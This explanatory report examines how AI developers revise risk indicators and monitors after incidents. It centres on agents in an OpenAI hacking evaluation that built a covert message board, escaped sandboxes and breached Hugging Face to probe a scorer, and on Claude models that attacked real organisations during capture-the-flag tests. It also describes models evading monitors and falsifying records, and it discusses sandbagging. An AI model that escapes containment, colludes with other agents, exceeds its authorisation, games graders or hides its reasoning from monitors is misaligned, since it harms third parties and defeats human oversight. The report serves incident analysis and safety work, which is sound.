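# Revising AI risk indicators after one surprising incident

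## What a warning sign is, and what it means for one to fail

AI risk indicators are measurements and observations that developers use to judge whether a system is becoming dangerous. Examples include a model's score on a hacking test and an alert from software that checks the model's actions as it works. Developers choose indicators in advance, based on what they expect could go wrong. Sometimes an incident happens that no indicator flagged, and the developer must decide what to change, usually based on that single case.

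Most large developers set out their indicators in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company watches for, how it measures them and what it will do when a model reaches a limit. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. All twelve described how they would update their policies. Nine defined capability levels that would call for new protections, and eight gave conditions under which they would halt development.

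### What a safety framework contains

A framework starts from a threat model, which is an account of how harm could come about. The developer uses it to work out what to measure (the indicators) and what level of each is worrying (the thresholds). A written rule (the criterion) then states when an indicator counts as a warning and what happens when it does.

The cybersecurity part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all of these pieces. The framework is still in force, although The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI is revising it. The threat model is that AI could remove the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out. OpenAI adds that a model able to act alone for long stretches could get past the company's own isolation and monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over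 every other risk. A model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

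OpenAI applied this criterion in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, before tests had confirmed the capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had placed the model at the Critical level.

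Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force in version 3.4 since July, pairs each capability threshold with measures Anthropic plans for itself and more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will treat the threshold for AI that automates research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. The planned response includes comprehensive logs of the company's AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports, published every three to six months. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, so the decision will depend more on judgement at the time than it would under a numerical rule.

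Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now in version 3.1, centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. One of them covers harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that it applies to models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews the case for its safety before an external launch. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner. The company derives its critical levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. This method, like that of every other framework, cannot produce an indicator for a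 path that nobody has thought of.

### Capability tests, behaviour tests and monitors

Indicators differ in what they measure, and an incident can escape each kind for its own reasons.

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model. A perfect score also means that the test cannot measure any later improvement. Models may also do worse on a test than they could, which is known as sandbagging. Where OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to test in a way that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper estimate of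 the model's ability. Even an accurate capability score does not show whether the model would ever use the ability without permission.

Behaviour tests address that gap by measuring how a model tends to act when it has a choice. OpenAI developed one in response to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation, planted "honeypots" (tempting targets that a model should not touch) around them, and recorded whether a model attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. With its production safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the figures describe behaviour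 under test conditions, not in normal use, and the same caution applies to any behaviour test.

A monitor checks real activity as it happens or shortly afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that works in stages. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces one at a time. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a complete criterion, with a trigger, a deadline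 and a default action, which is to pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Monitors can flag only what they cover, and The Next Web reported that no monitoring was running on the model in the Hugging Face incident. Monitors also depend on a model leaving traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its written reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

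The formal thresholds in safety frameworks mostly concern capability. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also starts from capabilities, but lets developers add behavioural tendencies. OpenAI lists the undermining of safeguards among its "Research Categories", which it studies but has not given High and Critical thresholds. A model can therefore start to behave in an alarming way without any change in the capabilities on which the thresholds are based.

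### Four possible outcomes

Any indicator either gives a warning or doesn't, and there either is or isn't something to warn about. As an invented example, suppose a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks in a month, a monitor checks every task, and in ten of them a model does something seriously unauthorised.

| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning in time** | Correct warning: 9 | False alarm: 1,000 |
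| **No warning in time** | Miss: 1 | Correct silence: 98,990 |

Sensitivity is the share of real incidents that the indicator flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1,000 out of 99,990, or about 1%. The base rate is how often incidents occur among all the cases in which they could, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. Sensitivity is calculated from the left-hand column and the false-alarm rate from the right-hand one, so neither depends on how rare incidents are. Rarity does strongly affect how many false alarms people must deal with for each correct warning. Here a false-alarm rate of 1% produces over a hundred, because harmless cases outnumber incidents by about ten thousand to one.

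An indicator can fail by missing an incident or by raising a false alarm. Lowering a monitor's alert threshold usually catches more incidents but also interrupts more harmless work. OpenAI accepted some of these interruptions when it released Astra, warning users that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

A single miss does not show that an indicator is bad. The monitor in the table misses one incident in ten even when it works as designed. A miss might be one of these expected failures or the first sign of a class of incidents that the monitor cannot detect, and nobody can tell which from the miss alone.

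Developers also don't see all four boxes equally well. Somebody investigates each alarm, so false alarms get counted, but a miss is counted only if someone discovers the incident another way, perhaps because the victim complains. Any sensitivity figure is therefore based only on known incidents and is probably too high. With capability thresholds, the difficulty is different. If a developer responds to a warning with strong safeguards and no harm follows, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may never have existed. Later testing confirmed Astra's level of capability but could not show whether the model would have caused harm without the extra precautions.

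### Fitting a rule to one case

Suppose a family misses a train because a level crossing on Mill Road was closed, and they decide never to take Mill Road to the station again. That rule would have let them catch the train that morning, but it will not help the next time, when the delay is a flat tyre or a lost ticket. A rule to leave fifteen minutes earlier would also have worked that morning, and it would help with many delays they have not yet had, though they would spend much more time waiting on platforms.

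Avoiding Mill Road is an example of overfitting, which means fitting a rule so closely to the cases it was made from that it does badly on new ones. Every real case mixes features that mattered with features that happened to be present, and an overfitted rule treats them alike. The danger is greatest with one case, because many rules, some very narrow and some very broad, would have caught the incident, and the incident alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

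A surprising incident creates a dilemma for the developer. If it leaves its list of indicators unchanged, it may miss the same thing again, but if it rewrites the list around the incident, it may catch a repeat and little else, while everyone believes the gap is closed.

OpenAI's results for Astra give a rough idea of how far a narrow and a broad measure can diverge. On the honeypot test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the rate of attempts fell from 56% for the older model to zero for Astra. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The improvement was much larger on the test closest to the incident, but this does not prove overfitting, because the two measures count different things and some of the simulation's flags may be false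 alarms that no improvement in the model would remove. Still, someone who saw only the honeypot result would think the problem had disappeared, even though Astra continued to draw flags in the simulation.

### What is different about AI

Other industries have long faced this dilemma, but usually with equipment that stays the same for years. An airline may fly one type of aircraft for decades, so a warning sign learned from one accident still applies to much the same machine when the next one happens. AI developers replace their models within months. In the single step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rose from High to Critical and the model's written reasoning became less useful to monitors. An indicator adjusted to the older model's weaknesses may measure something the newer one no longer does or does less visibly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*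 cites the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability as a reason it is hard to make AI safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Some thresholds have also become harder to judge as models approach them. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). The company therefore stopped relying on that assessment alone and wrote a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

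Serious incidents are also few, or at least few become public. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Even if all six had been misses of the same kind, they would be too few for a good estimate of how often an indicator fails. A developer that waited for enough cases to do the statistics properly would be waiting for harm to occur, and the models would have changed by then.

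AI developers have an advantage over accident investigators in other fields because they can run the model again after an incident. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that those it used in production at the time would have prevented the break-in. With a good enough record, a developer can also restart a model from a chosen point in the incident, change a detail and count how often it acts the same way. This technique, called resampling, can produce hundreds of observations from one incident. Because they all come from a single situation, they are much better evidence about why the model acted as it did there than about how often such situations arise.

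## Finding out which part of the warning system failed

A missing indicator is only one of four ways a warning system can fail, though it is the one people tend to assume after a surprising incident. A longer list of indicators doesn't fix the other three. Suppose that carbon monoxide poisons a family in their sleep. They may have owned only smoke alarms, in which case they needed another kind of alarm. But they may instead have kept a carbon monoxide alarm in the garage, or heard one and thought its battery was low, or owned one that its maker had set to sound only once the gas had made them too drowsy to get up.

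A developer's indicators can fail in the same four ways. If nothing on the list would have detected the danger, the developer has a missing indicator and needs to add one. If a suitable indicator existed but was not running where the incident happened, the developer has a coverage gap and needs to run the indicator in more places. If a signal reached somebody but led to nothing useful, it is an unanswered signal, and the developer has to change who receives alerts and what they can do about them. If the criterion was set at the wrong level, or was too vague for people to tell whether it applied, it is a faulty threshold and someone needs to rewrite it.

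The records of an incident often show which of these happened. The developer can run its existing indicators on those records. If one fires, the list was adequate, and investigators need to find out why the indicator didn't help at the time. It may not have been running where the incident occurred. If it was running and fired, they need to find out who saw the alert and what that person was supposed to do under the written rule. If the rule was clear and the person ignored it, that suggests an unanswered signal. If the rule left the decision open, that suggests a faulty threshold. If no indicator fires on the records, the developer can lower the thresholds and try again before concluding that it needs a new indicator. A long incident usually produces several signals that can fail in different ways, so it is better to classify each one separately than to classify the incident as a whole.

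### The signals before and after the break-in

In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to May, two months before anyone outside the company heard of it. Its agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computers. Many were not allowed to use the internet, but they could install software from a shared internal server. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on that server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and the server became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

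OpenAI's staff then received a series of signals.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation, and to the message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
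| 4 July | Heavy agent activity brought the server down | Staff began to restore it |
| 5 July | A monitoring alert led responders to signs that an intruder had administrator control of the server | OpenAI opened a security incident, took the server offline, closed the known route and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |

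OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. A day later, agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

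OpenAI lists no alert between the restart and 19 July, the period in which the whole attack took place. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Even the alert on 19 July was about attacks by agents on OpenAI's own research systems, and those attacks played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators connected the two on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

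### Sorting the signals

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". This describes two separate faults, missing a sign and failing to act on one.

The observation in late May was an unanswered signal. The team had seen the channel between agents and the way onto the internet that later made the attack possible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, adds that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

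The alert on 27 June is harder to classify. The tool worked, and responders investigated and correctly explained what they found. If a rule required them to stop a run in which agents had set up an unauthorised channel, this was another unanswered signal; otherwise, the threshold was at fault. A missing rule seems more likely, because after the incident OpenAI planned to write escalation triggers for this behaviour, which it says did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incident. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle the question. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary says they "should have".

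Whether the on-call staff made a poor decision also depends on how many similar alerts they were handling, and OpenAI has not included that number in either account. An evaluation that asks models to hack software will probably set off security tools fairly often. Someone who has traced the last twenty alerts to that evaluation and found nothing wrong has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

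The outage on 4 July points to a coverage gap. Agents had held administrator control of the server since 26 June and had created accounts on it, but they drew attention only when the server stopped working. OpenAI's tool for detecting unusual credential use raised the alert on 19 July, but in June it either was not monitoring this activity or did not classify it as unusual. OpenAI has since promised a consistent baseline of account and network monitoring across its research systems, which suggests that coverage had been uneven.

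On 5 July staff responded to the alert quickly, but they treated the problem only as a break-in to a server. They rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Responders had worked out on 27 June that agents were communicating through the server, but eight days later the people in charge still did not know. When the evaluations resumed on 7 July, OpenAI had closed one route without understanding why agents had been looking for routes. It now promises clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

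The clearest gap in monitoring was during the week of the attack. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning together with its actions. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI explained that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, in which advanced models had access to tools and to sensitive systems or networks. An evaluation inside a sandbox would have looked safer, but that judgement depended on the sandbox containing the agents, and when agents got out, OpenAI was not monitoring them.

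A monitor would have had plenty to read. METR found that agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, even while working out how to falsify the record of their actions. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

People inside the company may also have known about the gap. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives to say that the newest models were not being monitored appropriately during tests. According to the employees, executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models came out on time, and nobody added any security measures. If that is right, the coverage gap remained because nobody acted on the employees' warning, a failure that better automated indicators would not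 have fixed.

### Was any indicator missing?

The best candidate is the set of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved. OpenAI had the results to identify these tasks before July, and it could have watched agents more closely when they were stuck on one. Nothing in its account suggests that it treated them as a warning sign.

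An indicator of this kind would need care. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the way the task demands, but only 22% of tasks went unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or models got credit for some impossible tasks by other means. The second explanation is quite possible, because METR understood that OpenAI's automatic scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. If it is right, a list of unsolved tasks would leave out some of the impossible ones.

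The incident also raised doubts about a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. Four days after the company disclosed its role, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported experts' view that the models might already have crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to pause development. A model can reach this threshold by mastering attacks on many well-protected systems. The agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in systems at two companies. It is unclear from the framework's wording whether two companies' systems count as "many", or whether a threshold written for one model applies to 700 copies working together, as the agents did.

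OpenAI gave no verdict on this in its technical report, although it stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. The lower threshold, High, would not have helped much, because it requires safeguards before release and OpenAI never planned to release this model. Adding more hacking tests to such a framework would not fix this problem, because the tests were producing evidence of dangerous capability. OpenAI lacked a clear rule for what should happen to an internal model while testing was still going on.

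### How much outsiders have confirmed

The sorting above would have given a different result in July. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) blamed a previously unknown software flaw and promised protections that included better monitoring during internal testing. It did not mention the signals from May and June. Anyone who sorted the incident that week would have found a coverage gap and probably looked no further, since the unanswered signals became public only five weeks later.

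The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents were after the solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by forbidden means. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack was unnecessary even for the agents' own purposes. A developer that had rushed out an alert for attempts to download answer keys would have been monitoring behavior that reflected only a secondary motive.

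METR's investigation is the main independent evidence, but its limited scope makes it a better source on how the agents behaved than on which part of the warning system failed. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans for fixing them. The evidence on the observation in May, the decision on 27 June, the response in early July and the alert on 19 July comes almost entirely from what OpenAI has chosen to publish.

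OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in the places METR marks in the text.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and often accepting the agents' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had lied. The number of messages is probably METR's most reliable figure, because it comes from a copy of the message board. METR's conclusions about motives depend more on the model's reading.

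Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained more specifically that OpenAI's technical report includes none of its employees' reasoning. Without knowing why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff misapplied a rule or had none to apply. These failures need different remedies.

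### What OpenAI changed

Much of OpenAI's response aims to prevent incidents rather than warn of them. It has isolated its sandboxes more tightly, cut back internet access, and begun training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible. The changes that affect the warning system fall under the four kinds of miss as follows.

| Kind of miss | OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|
| Missing indicator | New detection signals; decoys that reveal an intruder; audits that look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour |
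| Coverage gap | Chain-of-thought monitoring of all training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; the same basic security monitoring across research systems |
| Unanswered signal | Round-the-clock paging; a list of teams that must take part in a response; tools for halting a whole class of evaluations at once |
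| Faulty threshold | Severity levels that determine when staff must escalate; the 30-minute rule for pausing after severe alerts; limits that trigger action during training |

This incident may not have prompted all of these changes. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards it announced on 18 August were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra's hacking ability was the other reason. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra-class models use tools, including in everyday work.

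A longer checklist would have provided only what is in the top row of the table. Suppose OpenAI had added "agents communicating through unapproved channels" to its list of indicators in April. The team in late May and the responders on 27 June both saw this happening without that entry. The entry would not have helped during the attack, because no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning or checking their actions against a list.

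The entry might still have helped. OpenAI's leaders did not see why communication between agents mattered, and a list that named it as a danger might have made them, or the on-call staff, take it more seriously. But to act on it, staff would also have needed an instruction to stop the run and someone with the authority to carry it out. OpenAI would then have been repairing its threshold and its response as well, and adding the indicator would have been the smallest part of the work.

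Of the changes, the rule on pausing would probably have made the most difference to how staff responded to the signals they did receive. On 27 June responders needed a reason to stop the run. Under the 30-minute rule they would have needed to show that the alert was false to keep it going, and they had already established that it was true. The rule would also have shortened the response on 19 July. In the five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping runs, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached stored passwords and keys.

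This holds only if the system ranks such alerts among the most severe, because the pause applies only to those. When OpenAI published its plan in August, the wider monitoring was already required and the paging was in place, but the company was still developing the severity levels and had not settled who would decide on stopping and restarting. The coverage gap was therefore closer to being fixed than the faults behind the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

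OpenAI also cannot tell from one incident which kind of miss is most common at the company, but it may have the records to find out. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging among other things that it had ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments adequately. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about the full set. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the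 state's count is right, sorting those incidents by kind of miss would give OpenAI a much better idea of whether it needs more indicators or needs to use the ones it has.

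## Establishing the cause before changing any criterion

Sorting the misses shows a developer which part of its warning system to repair but not why the model acted as it did, and a new criterion depends on both. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. The log may look much the same whether the model was confused and thought it was speeding up a slow program or meant to escape oversight. A simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough for a confused model, but a model that means to escape oversight will get around the filter, so the developer needs something stronger and more expensive.

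Developers usually give their first explanation of an incident when they know the least about it. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company has the quickest access to the technical evidence but also has strong commercial, political and reputational reasons to settle on a coherent story. In 2026 Anthropic published an explanation of a set of incidents and withdrew it six weeks later.

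### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that versions of its model Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.

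Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve its exercise and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, went looking for it and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped late in the run, after working out that the company was real.

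Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. A week later it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting. It cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately.

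A developer that based its criteria on this explanation would have focused on test environments. It might, sensibly, have required an alert whenever a supposedly sealed environment reached the internet. But it would have had no reason to examine models' reasoning, and some reason to worry less as models improved.

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic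 still thinks that none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment, but the operational failure explains only how the models got onto the internet.

### What the models wrote and what they could recognise

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To find out whether the evidence justified this, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in 27%.

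The comparison is slightly unfair to the model because the copies had to answer a direct question that the model could ignore. But this difference can explain only the 27% where the model took no position. In most of its actions, the model took the wrong position.

Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The rate fell to around 15% within a couple of hundred actions and was near zero when the model published the package, even though it had by then seen far more evidence that the internet was real. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that its answer would stay private (27% against 13%). Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity gave some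 hints of unstated doubt, but the company treats them as inconclusive.

The other models had gone wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 wrote that the website was real and had real users, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but it conceded every time that it had none when asked who had granted the authorisation and whether that covered a real company's live system.

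A fourth incident, missed in the first search of the transcripts, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated other people's machines as part of the exercise. A criterion based on the July explanation would be whether a model mistook the real internet for a simulation. It would have covered the incidents involving Mythos 5 and the research model, but not those involving Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

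### Resampling step by step

A transcript can suggest why a model acted, but investigators also need to know what it would have done under different conditions, which they can test by resampling.

1. Choose a decision point in the record, such as the moment just before the model commits to a harmful plan.
2. Give the model everything it had seen up to that point and let it continue. Repeat this many times and count how often it takes the harmful action. This gives a baseline rate.
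3. Alter one piece of evidence in the record, leave the rest alone, and run the model many times again.
4. Compare the two rates. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the altered evidence affects what the model does.

Changing only one thing matters, because an investigator who changes two cannot tell which of them had the effect.

Anthropic reran the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. In about 11% of reruns with the record unaltered, the model wrote that its target might be real, and in about 45% it acted outside the exercise. When the researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote this in about 88% of reruns, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%.

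Weakening Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation did not lead to fewer attacks. This is the strongest piece of evidence against the July explanation, that the model attacked because it held that belief. Anthropic ran similar tests with other changes.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
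| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | It engaged with the real site in 67% of reruns, against 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | It engaged with the site in 23% of reruns, nearly always only to read |
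| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | It left the site alone in every rerun |

Permission mattered for Opus 4.7, but signs that the company was real made no difference because the model already treated it as real. An indicator for this failure would need to detect when a model acts on a system without checking whether anyone has authorised it. For Mythos 5, the results with the reminder suggest that a few turns of the model's own activity can outweigh an instruction. A criterion that counted a warning at the start of a long task as a safeguard would rely on an effect that wears off quickly.

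Resampling has weaknesses. Each rerun starts from everything the model did before the decision point, so some of the bad behaviour may be a continuation of what the model was already doing. When a rerun lasts several turns, another Claude model has to invent the replies from outside systems. AI graders also classified most of the results, and a grader may be too strict or too lenient. Such errors usually distort both sides of a comparison, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

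The method also depends on good records. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a developer needs at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system, and even these may not be enough if the model was interacting with live services. A developer that discards these records has only the model's own account of its reasons, which is where Anthropic went wrong in July.

### The model that stopped by itself

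The most reassuring fact in the July report was that the research model backed off after recognising a real company. For September, Anthropic reran the model from the point of recognition, letting it continue for up to ten actions each time. It backed off before the end of the rerun in only about 5.5% of cases.

The model might still have stopped eventually. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if its decisions depend heavily on one another, a run that continues past one opportunity to stop may continue past all the rest. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. In either case, nobody could have relied on the model to stop promptly, and it could have done a lot of damage in 500 actions.

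The July comparison between models was partly right. At this same point, Mythos 5 backed off in under 1% of reruns and Opus 4.7 never did, so the research model was the most likely of the three to stop. But newer models are not reliably better. At the earlier moment when the research model began to attack neighbouring systems, the newer Claude Opus 5 almost never held back, while the much older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

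Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described the underlying error in 1988, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In five studies, they gave students accounts of other people's decisions under uncertainty. In one account, a surgeon decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The man recovers in one version and dies in the other. The students rated the decision more highly when it turned out well, even though the surgeon knew the same things in both versions. Students who were asked generally agreed that the outcome should not count.

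Anthropic had likewise seen one run end well and given the model credit for it. The underlying rate was 5.5%, so the good ending was mostly luck. A developer can just as easily see one run end badly and wrongly conclude that the model is unusually dangerous.

In further resampling, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the research model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its broken task eight times, but a configuration error blocked the command. Both cases suggest that watching for impossible tasks that a model cannot end could help with prevention. The unsolved tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed before the Hugging Face break-in were similar.

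### Recreating the situation from the start

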